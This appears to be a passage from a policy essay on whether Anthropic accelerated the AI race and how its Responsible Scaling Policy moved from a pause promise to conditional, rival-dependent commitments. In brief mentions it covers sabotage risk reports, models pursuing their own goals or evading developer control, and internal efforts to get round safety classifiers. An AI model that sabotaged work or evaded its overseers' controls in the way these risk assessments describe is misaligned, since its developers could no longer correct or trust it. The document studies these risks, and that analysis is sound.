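Later products are better evidence that Anthropic led. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor. Google showed a similar system in December, and OpenAI released one in January 2025. In February, Anthropic introduced Claude Code, an agent that writes software from the command line. OpenAI followed with its own in April, and Google in June.

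As with the safety frameworks, these dates don't prove influence, because Google and OpenAI may already have been building such products. But anyone who credits Anthropic with its rivals' safety frameworks because it published first should also be willing to hold it partly responsible for their coding agents. Copying went the other way too. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first widely used model that reasons at length before answering, and Anthropic offered a similar feature five months later.

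Rivals can also use a model's answers to train a cheaper model to imitate it, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic tries to stop them, but they can copy Claude this way only because Anthropic sells access to it.

### Money and people

Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when Todd wrote in 2026. Developers use revenue to buy the compute they need to build better models.

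Anthropic has probably brought new money into the industry, because the industry's total revenue would not have grown faster if Anthropic had only taken customers from OpenAI. Some of Anthropic's customers would otherwise have bought a coding agent from another company, though perhaps later.

Anthropic's first investors made a similar argument about themselves. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led the company's first funding round, thinks the founders could easily have raised the same money from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. He invests in AI companies and spends the proceeds on AI safety. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest, partly to avoid signaling approval of Anthropic's plans and partly because owning shares might bias his opinion of them. Tallinn's argument is a plausible defense of the investors, but it doesn't reduce Anthropic's effect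 on the race, because in his account the company would have existed either way.

Talent may have been harder to replace than money. Samin, a critic of Anthropic, claims that OpenAI was once able to hire many people because it was a nonprofit, and that Anthropic now attracts people worried about AI by talking publicly about safety. Someone who would never have worked for an ordinary AI company might join a careful one and then spend years making its models more capable.

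Not everyone who joins an AI company to make it safer works on capabilities. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes leaving a major funder of AI safety to help design Claude's character. Defenders of joining also argue that if worried people refused to work on capabilities, AI companies would fill up with staff who don't worry, and that this would do more harm than the slightly slower progress would do good. They may be right about one engineer's choice, but their argument is a weaker defense of founding a company, which can recruit hundreds of engineers and raise billions of dollars.

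### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR, an outside group, estimated that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They compared the latest year with March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

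The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

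METR guesses that AI's own contribution to research causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. The public can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are a sensible precaution if rivals copy techniques, but a company might also make them to protect its trade secrets.

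Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown whether the acceleration can continue. He adds that someone looking only at public models could still see steady progress with one jump, at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included.

Doubling the overall pace takes a much larger increase in research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, treats capability as depending on how much compute a developer uses for training and how efficiently it uses that compute. If each once contributed one unit of progress a year and compute still does, efficiency must contribute three to raise the total from two units to four. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates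 that efficiency has to improve two to three times as fast as before.

Finding more efficient methods takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, labor has to rise by the square of the increase in progress, so two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the labor. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates that labor would have to rise tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as productive.

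Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the main threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

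### What would have happened without Anthropic

These figures all compare Anthropic with its own past, so they don't measure how much it has accelerated the field. That would require a comparison with how fast everyone would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

Without Anthropic, many of its researchers would probably have stayed at OpenAI or gone to Google. Other developers would have rented at least some of its chips, since the industry can't buy enough. If AI causes most of the current acceleration, any rival with equally good models can speed up the same way. Amodei's case for taking part likewise assumes that a sizable number of companies can build powerful AI.

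Anthropic's direct effect on the pace of the race is roughly limited by the size of its lead. If it were one month ahead of the next developer and disappeared tomorrow, the frontier would move back by one month. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be no longer than that, which weakens the plan to use the lead for safety but supports the claim that rivals would have reached the same point anyway.

The indirect effect could be much larger. Suppose competition from Anthropic has made its rivals work 10% faster for five years. They would now be six months ahead of where they would otherwise have been. Comparing Anthropic with its rivals would not reveal this, because the competition would have sped them all up.

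Shortening the dangerous period by even a month could matter. In Gan's model of three racing developers, doing so raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 77%. Gan assumed the race was already very dangerous, but an increase of two percentage points would cancel more than half of the 3.75 points that the newcomer in the break-even example gained by joining.

Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. In his November essay, he says that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly for six years but that its record supports the overall strategy. He also says it has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He doesn't estimate how much Anthropic accelerated anyone, so he gives only one side of the comparison his conclusion depends on.

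### The belief that one must lead

A former Anthropic employee thinks the comparison now goes against the company. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes joining in October 2024, coming to lead a research infrastructure team, and leaving about three months before writing. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders and staff sincerely want to do good, and sees this as part of the problem. If they are more likely than their competitors to use AI well, keeping Anthropic ahead looks like an altruistic duty, and almost any compromise that keeps it ahead becomes easier to justify.

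According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh arrived seven months after Claude 3, so the account of the early years is secondhand, but it supports the people who thought the company had once meant to hold back.

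According to Zarkesh, Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese developers a model to distill, and pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. The letter contains no measurements, so it is more useful as evidence of how people inside the company think than as evidence that Anthropic sped up the race.

Zarkesh's most original argument is that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals. Anthropic justifies its speed partly by saying that others can't be trusted to lead, so the more charitably it views OpenAI, the harder its own acceleration is to defend. Employees have a similar incentive, because admitting that a rival shares their concerns means asking whether their own work has done harm. These incentives can make a competitor's safety measure look like a tactic.

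In the race models, enmity is a fixed number, but if Zarkesh is right, taking part can raise it. A developer enters because it distrusts the leader, needs that distrust to justify staying, and so becomes less willing to let anyone else win. In the earlier example with three developers, high enmity led a cautious newcomer to enter even though its entry raised the risk.

Zarkesh's main example is OpenAI's recent decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and are among the most closely guarded numbers in the industry. OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate, and Zarkesh calls the decision "a true olive branch". In the letter, Zarkesh also admits that OpenAI may favor this measure because rules based on it would suit its competitive position. Karpf raised the same suspicion about Amodei's call for a slower race.

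Zarkesh still gives Anthropic a great deal of credit, including for delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety. Those decisions also show that Anthropic does not always put its lead first.

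## What became of the promise to pause?

Anthropic once promised in writing to stop making its models more capable whenever its precautions fell behind. A developer that kept such a promise could lose its place in the race, so the promise was a test of whether a company can compete and still hold itself to such a limit. Anthropic loosened the promise in 2024 and dropped it in February 2026.

### The 2023 commitment

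The first RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic could not train such a model until its security was good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model, and no one could use the model until experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it.

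Anthropic promised that if it could not meet these requirements, it would stop training more capable models, delay releasing new ones, or both. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Under the procedure, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and it aimed to set the alarm at a sixth of the dangerous level. A model just below the alarm threshold at one test could therefore reach at most two thirds of the dangerous level by the next. If the alarm went off before the required security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and check for a false alarm. If the model was in fact close to the dangerous level, Anthropic would resume training only once the security was in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock it down and consider deleting it.

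Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, saying it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. It allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic said it would consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as it could.

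Anthropic could also change the policy, but only if its board approved the revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors. Anthropic expected most revisions to be small.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's request for safety policies, describes the RSP as a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting". It calls the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the RSP.

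### How the promise loosened

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, still opened by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it loosened the requirements. It allowed up to six months between rounds of tests instead of three, dropped the sixfold safety margin because Anthropic couldn't yet measure one reliably, and replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from danger.

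Some of these changes followed from a year of experience. Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the margin. It judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe.

The more important change in 2024 was a new exception for competitors. As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. This condition was easier to meet than the 2023 exception, which had required both a reckless actor and an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic put the new exception in a footnote and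 left the unqualified commitment in the opening summary.

In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define each safety level before training models at the level below. On May 14, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from many people using one without safeguards. Later that month, it activated ASL-3 protections for the first time. The first sentence of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the "public commitment".

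The policy did have some effect at this level. Anthropic says the ASL-3 requirements pushed it to build better classifiers for blocking help with biological and chemical weapons. This is the company's own assessment, but it is plausible because a team that can delay a release gets attention from the rest of the company.

The next threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company would have to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and show how it had dealt with them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but wrote that ruling it out confidently was becoming harder. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, and two weeks later it removed the threshold.

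### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, no longer includes a general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
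| Help expert teams make new weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, which probably requires security against hostile states |
| Commit sabotage inside organizations that rely on it heavily | Report on the models' abilities and behavior, monitoring and overall risk | Make a strong argument that AI won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
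| Automate or dramatically speed up research | Attempt ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test the models' behavior and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that neither hostile states, malicious insiders nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

As the last row shows, Anthropic can meet its own standard by doing everything in its plan and still have an unsafe model, while the recommendation's standard is whether the model is safe. The company writes that it can't by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

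Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use. For future safeguards, Anthropic used to start from strong requirements, which it could lower if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and adds to them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

To replace some of the lost pressure, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals. It grades its own progress on them but does not treat them as hard commitments. It says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it is about to miss it. One goal was to find ways around its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all outside participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough that missing it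 would have been embarrassing, but Anthropic chose it, ran the comparison and graded the result.

Version 3.0 also introduced the Risk Reports described earlier. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

Additional rules apply if Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because rivals have already made the world dangerous. Suppose other companies' models create a 10% risk of catastrophe and a new Claude would add one percentage point. That addition is a terrible risk in absolute terms but a small share of the total, and Anthropic could use this comparison to justify continuing. It would then have to describe its rivals' capabilities and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, list the benefits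 of continuing, and report what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role, both the board and the Trust would have to approve the report.

Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see everything in the report that the company can legally show them. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, and they may criticize both the report and how the company treated them. However, this review is mandatory only in the narrow case described earlier, and the company decides whether a model is capable enough to fall under it.

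### What Anthropic will do if its rivals are careful

Appendix A, which covers competitors, still contains some promises to delay. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
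- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.
- If one competitor has a clearly better precaution, Anthropic will try to match it, as described earlier, but it won't necessarily delay.

The table compares the main versions in a case where Anthropic has a highly capable model but lacks the safeguards it thinks the model needs.

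| Situation | 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Pause | Pause | Delay until it has the safeguards or loses its lead |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| At least one close rival lacks strong safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its safeguards | May continue |

The bottom row is the situation that race models predict, and the one in which the original promise would have mattered most. A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the duty to delay, even if all the others are careful.

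Anthropic can also now continue when it is unsure about its rivals. It has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about them, and it admits that it will often not know enough to tell whether a scenario applies. Under the 2023 policy, what it knew about rivals mattered only in an emergency.

Appendix A is a conditional commitment that resembles the cautious strategy in the assurance game, where each developer holds back if it expects the others to. Suppose two equally advanced developers adopted it word for word. If both already had strong safeguards, each would have to keep them. If neither had them, both could keep racing and still comply. Neither would have to delay, because neither would be clearly ahead or have evidence that its rival was careful. To reach the safer outcome, one would have to hold back first, which Appendix A permits but does not require.

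### Changes from April to July 2026

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by early July. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause in cases that Appendix A does not cover and added that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It also let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and required the Trust to approve the reviewers. This was an improvement because executives no longer controlled when a review would happen.

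In May, Anthropic redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now crosses it if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, rewrote the threshold for automated research. Anthropic meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects the doubled rate of progress described earlier and AI is a likely cause. For example, if compute and efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate, two years' growth would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold.

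The July revision also settled the difficult case in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI's help, and AI restores the old rate. AI has then doubled the speed of progress, but Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. This is a reasonable definition of a runaway process, but it means AI could be doing half the work of advancing AI without triggering the strictest part of the policy.

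Version 3.4 also changed who can read the reports. Anthropic had promised to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, who could object if the public version left out too much. It now promises to show the complete reports to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. In return, it has to publicly disclose the existence of each redaction.

Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the announcement relied on expected future models, but the difference affects what the policy requires. Appendix A covers models that Anthropic expects to develop imminently, while mandatory outside review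 depends on whether a Risk Report covers a highly capable model.

Even so, Appendix A probably doesn't require a delay now. If Anthropic's lead is less than a month, as CA23 estimates, the first commitment doesn't apply, and the second would apply only if there were strong evidence that every close rival is careful. Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models that month, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy allowed this pause and also allows Anthropic to end it.

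### Competitor clauses at other companies

Several other developers also let their safeguards depend on what rivals do. The table compares Anthropic's last two approaches with frameworks that three rivals published in 2025.

| Framework | When a developer may use weaker safeguards because of rivals | What it must disclose if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | The overall risk from AI, including its own |
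| Anthropic, February 2026 | No special permission needed, unless it is clearly ahead or all close rivals are careful | How it compares with rivals, how this affected its decision, and its efforts to get better regulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards | That it has lowered its requirements, with information showing that they are still stricter than the rival's |
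| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar precautions | Nothing specific to this case |
| Meta, February 2025 | Existing tools already give the same dangerous help, so Meta's model does not "uniquely enable" an attack | Nothing specific to this case |

OpenAI's clause is the strictest of these. The company must rigorously confirm that a rival has already developed or released such a system, and must judge that lowering its own requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But OpenAI makes that judgment itself, and keeping its safeguards stricter than the rival's is a low standard if the rival has almost none. If the rival became more careless, OpenAI could lower its requirements again.

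Google DeepMind's condition is much vaguer. The company reasons that some precautions do society little good unless every relevant developer takes them, so whether it adopts them may depend on what others do. It doesn't have to identify a careless rival or announce that it is relying on the condition.

Meta's framework has no separate exception because its definition of danger already includes a comparison with rivals' models. Read literally, that definition could keep Meta's model out of the most dangerous category if a rival's model were equally helpful. Under its own framework, Microsoft similarly considers how much a model adds to the tools people already have, including models that anyone can download.

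A promise to match the safest competitor would be more useful for a race to the top, and Anthropic's third commitment in Appendix A comes close to one. The other developers' clauses let them weaken their safeguards in response to a rival's conduct but never require them to adopt stronger ones.

### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic's main reason was that one company's pause might make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

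Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism. He said that with AI advancing so quickly, unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow AI down without regulators.

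Anthropic had already considered dangerous rivals in 2023, however, and decided that they would not excuse it from pausing. By 2026, it expected less help from governments. It had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, the world would recognize the danger and governments would coordinate safeguards that no company could manage alone. Instead, it found that policymakers had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

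Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. By early 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results weren't enough to prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models came out before such studies could finish. The company took precautions anyway, but it couldn't use such uncertain evidence to persuade other developers or governments to act.

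A strict threshold can also give a company a reason not to admit crossing it. If crossing it means an expensive delay, staff will look harder for evidence that a model is still below the threshold. Anthropic expects to be more candid if it can describe a danger without automatically having to stop.

These are good reasons to replace rigid tests, but they don't all justify dropping the pause. Anthropic could have kept a duty to stop whenever its board, its Trust or an outside reviewer judged the danger unacceptable. Only the arguments about competitors and about impossible safeguards count directly against such a duty.

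### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, concedes part of the critics' case. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But he says the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

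Karnofsky also argues that the policy's original purpose was to build agreement on when AI should pause, which governments could then turn into regulation. Before joining the debate over version 3.0, he had written that early voluntary commitments could contain "escape clauses" in case a less careful developer was about to take the lead. He thinks the political will to slow AI down has fallen well short of what he hoped, and that publishing plans and risks is now a better way to encourage auditing and laws. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and a commenter complained that few critics had mentioned his financial interest in the company.

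The most detailed evidence against Anthropic comes from another commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, who had been asking employees whether the company had broken an earlier promise not to push the frontier. The commenter said that employees had answered more than a dozen times that the RSP, by contrast, was binding. In almost every conversation, employees distinguished the RSP from any vague earlier promise and said that critics should hold the company to the RSP. The commenter accepted that Karnofsky himself had always been clear, and blamed other staff for the impression that the policy was binding.

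A second critic wrote that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions. Karnofsky guessed that such claims had some truth but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. A defender of the original policy argued that the text had always made clear when Anthropic would pause, and that whether the text might change was a separate question. The first commenter replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

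These are recollections of private conversations, but Anthropic's public statements support them. It told the British government that it was acting unilaterally, and it called the policy a public commitment until 2026. The 2023 version gave readers good reason to think that competitors' behavior would not release Anthropic from its promise, but a careful reader of the October 2024 version should have noticed that it could. Some people saw the weakness long before version 3.0. One commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* called the company's presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause.

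Anthropic did not violate the policy by dropping the pause, because it first changed the text through its own procedure. But it withdrew a promise that it had encouraged people to rely on, shortly before the promise was likely to become difficult to keep.

Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, disliked the revision at first but became more positive as they studied it. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it wouldn't, keeping the promise would only have tempted the company to use its exception and argue that its contribution to the danger was small. They think it is better to be honest that a pause is unlikely, and they value the new reports because these also cover models that the public can't use.

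Williams and Freund still see serious losses. A company that had promised to pause would have faced intense public scrutiny if it released a dangerous model, and an actual pause would have been a convincing warning that could have prompted others to act. A report in which a company admits to a high risk but defends the release won't have the same effect. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models. And they argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it.

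In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) treats trust as the central issue. He summarizes the main change as the end of Anthropic's commitment not to release potentially unsafe models even if somebody else did so first. The new policy is looser than his summary suggests, because it doesn't require a careless rival to have released anything. Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every developer's safety commitments worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund likewise worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. That loss could outweigh whatever the original promise was worth.

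In his November essay, Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, but he still promises that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike the 2023 promise, this one has no exception for competitors, but it also has no tests, procedure or outside judge, so it depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe.

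## Do concessions wear away the norms they were meant to protect?

A developer that joined the race to promote caution may damage both its own reputation and the norms it meant to protect when it makes exceptions for itself. A norm is a shared expectation of conduct that holds because people expect others to keep it, so one visible exception can weaken it for everyone.

Critics give several reasons to expect concessions to wear away these norms. Rivals may stop trusting the promises of a developer that makes concessions, and its weakened commitments may become the most that anyone asks of other developers. Small concessions may add up to a large one, money and status may bias the developer's judgment, and every other developer can use the same excuse. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

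### Trust and the two-thirds threshold

In the assurance game described earlier, a developer expects to do better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. Suppose it puts the chance at 75%. Holding back is then worth 3 on average, and racing is worth 2.75. If a concession by the rival lowers the estimate to 60%, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the developer races.

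Fairly weak evidence can cause a drop of this size. Suppose a rival is either reliable and certain to hold back, or unreliable and certain to race. A 75% chance that it is reliable means odds of 3 to 1. If an unreliable developer is twice as likely as a reliable one to drop a particular promise, seeing the rival drop it halves the odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If both kinds were equally likely to drop it, the odds would stay the same. A concession therefore does harm to the extent that an unreliable developer would be more likely than a reliable one to make it.

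The starting level of trust also matters. A fall from 95% to 80% stays above the threshold and a fall from 50% to 35% stays below it, so neither changes anything. If the race is really a prisoner's dilemma, trust makes no difference.

But in a larger group, distrust of one developer can undo everyone's restraint. Suppose each of five developers thinks each of the others is 95% likely to hold back, and a single one racing cancels the benefit. Each developer then puts the chance that all four others hold back at 81%. If trust in one of them falls to 75%, that chance falls to 64%, and the developers that distrust it do better by racing, even if it was going to hold back.

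The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can make a promise or threat believable by making it costly to go back on. An army that burns the bridge behind it convinces the enemy that it will fight, because it can no longer retreat. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why good intentions can't replace such commitments. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and announces that it won't build dams there. People know that the government will want to protect the houses once there are enough of them, so they build anyway. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce is not the best plan to carry out later.

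Anthropic's promise to pause had the same weakness. It was easy to make in 2023, when no model was near the dangerous thresholds, and would have been hard to keep by 2026. Anthropic's board could also change it. A rival that understood this would never have counted on a pause, so it would have learned little when Anthropic dropped the promise. Employees and supporters did count on it, as their complaints about version 3.0 show. The lost trust will probably affect who is willing to work for Anthropic or defend it more than what OpenAI or Google does next, but Anthropic relies on its employees and supporters to put pressure on its rivals.

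Defenders of the revision can reply that making a promise nobody will keep teaches people to ignore promises in general. This is a good argument for honesty, but false confidence in a rival can protect everyone until somebody discovers that it is false. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is 75% likely to hold back when the true figure is 60%. By holding back, the developer loses 0.2 on average compared with racing. But the two developers' combined payoff is 6.0, and it would be only 3.4 if the developer knew the truth and raced.

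### The most careful developer as a ceiling

Rivals and regulators may treat the most careful developer's position as the most that anyone can reasonably demand, so when that developer loosens its commitments, the standard for every developer may fall. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives developers a reason to loosen their commitments further.

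Some limits are especially hard to replace once somebody has crossed them. Schelling's example was poison gas, which armies in Europe did not use on the battlefield in the Second World War. "No gas" is a simple rule, while "some gas" leads to arguments about how much, where and against whom. Anthropic's original rule, no training without the required safeguards, was closer to "no gas" than its current rule, which often depends on whether somebody has made a strong enough argument.

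Military work is an example of a simple limit weakening across an industry. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on military work from its usage policy. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defense agencies, and a few days later Anthropic announced that it would supply Claude to them through the contractor Palantir. In December, OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, and its executives mentioned the global competition for AI leadership.

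By the time Google changed its policy, its main rivals had already changed theirs, which made its decision easier to defend. But the American government wanted to buy AI throughout this period, and that demand could explain all of these changes. Anthropic, the cautious developer in this case, also relaxed its limits after others had. It later refused the Pentagon's terms, so a narrower limit held after the wider one had collapsed.

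Anthropic also added an exception for careless competitors before Google DeepMind and OpenAI did, but as with the safety frameworks themselves, the order doesn't prove that Anthropic influenced the others.

Removing a rule that weakened a norm may not restore the norm. For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centers in Haifa where some parents collected their children late. Six of the centers introduced a small fine. Late pickups there roughly doubled, and parents kept coming late after the centers removed the fine. One explanation is that parents began to see lateness as something they could buy. Disclosure rules could have a similar effect on AI developers. If a company may weaken its safeguards as long as it publishes an explanation, its managers may come to think that publishing one makes weakening them acceptable.

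However, a norm held only by companies that have dropped out of the race doesn't restrain anyone who has a dangerous model. A weaker rule that the three leading developers follow could prevent more harm than a strict one that only their former competitors endorse. This argument supports concessions that lead rivals to adopt the weaker rule, but not concessions that merely keep the cautious developer in business.

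### The draft federal bill

Anthropic's draft bill is a good test of the ceiling argument because Congress already had a stronger proposal, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Anthropic then gave its draft to a few congressional offices, and *Politico* published it on October 16.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would check the models and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could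 pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the two bills and finds Anthropic's weaker in several ways:

- It had no standards or licenses for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
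- A court would decide whether to block a model without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm from blocking the model, but the text did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model alone.
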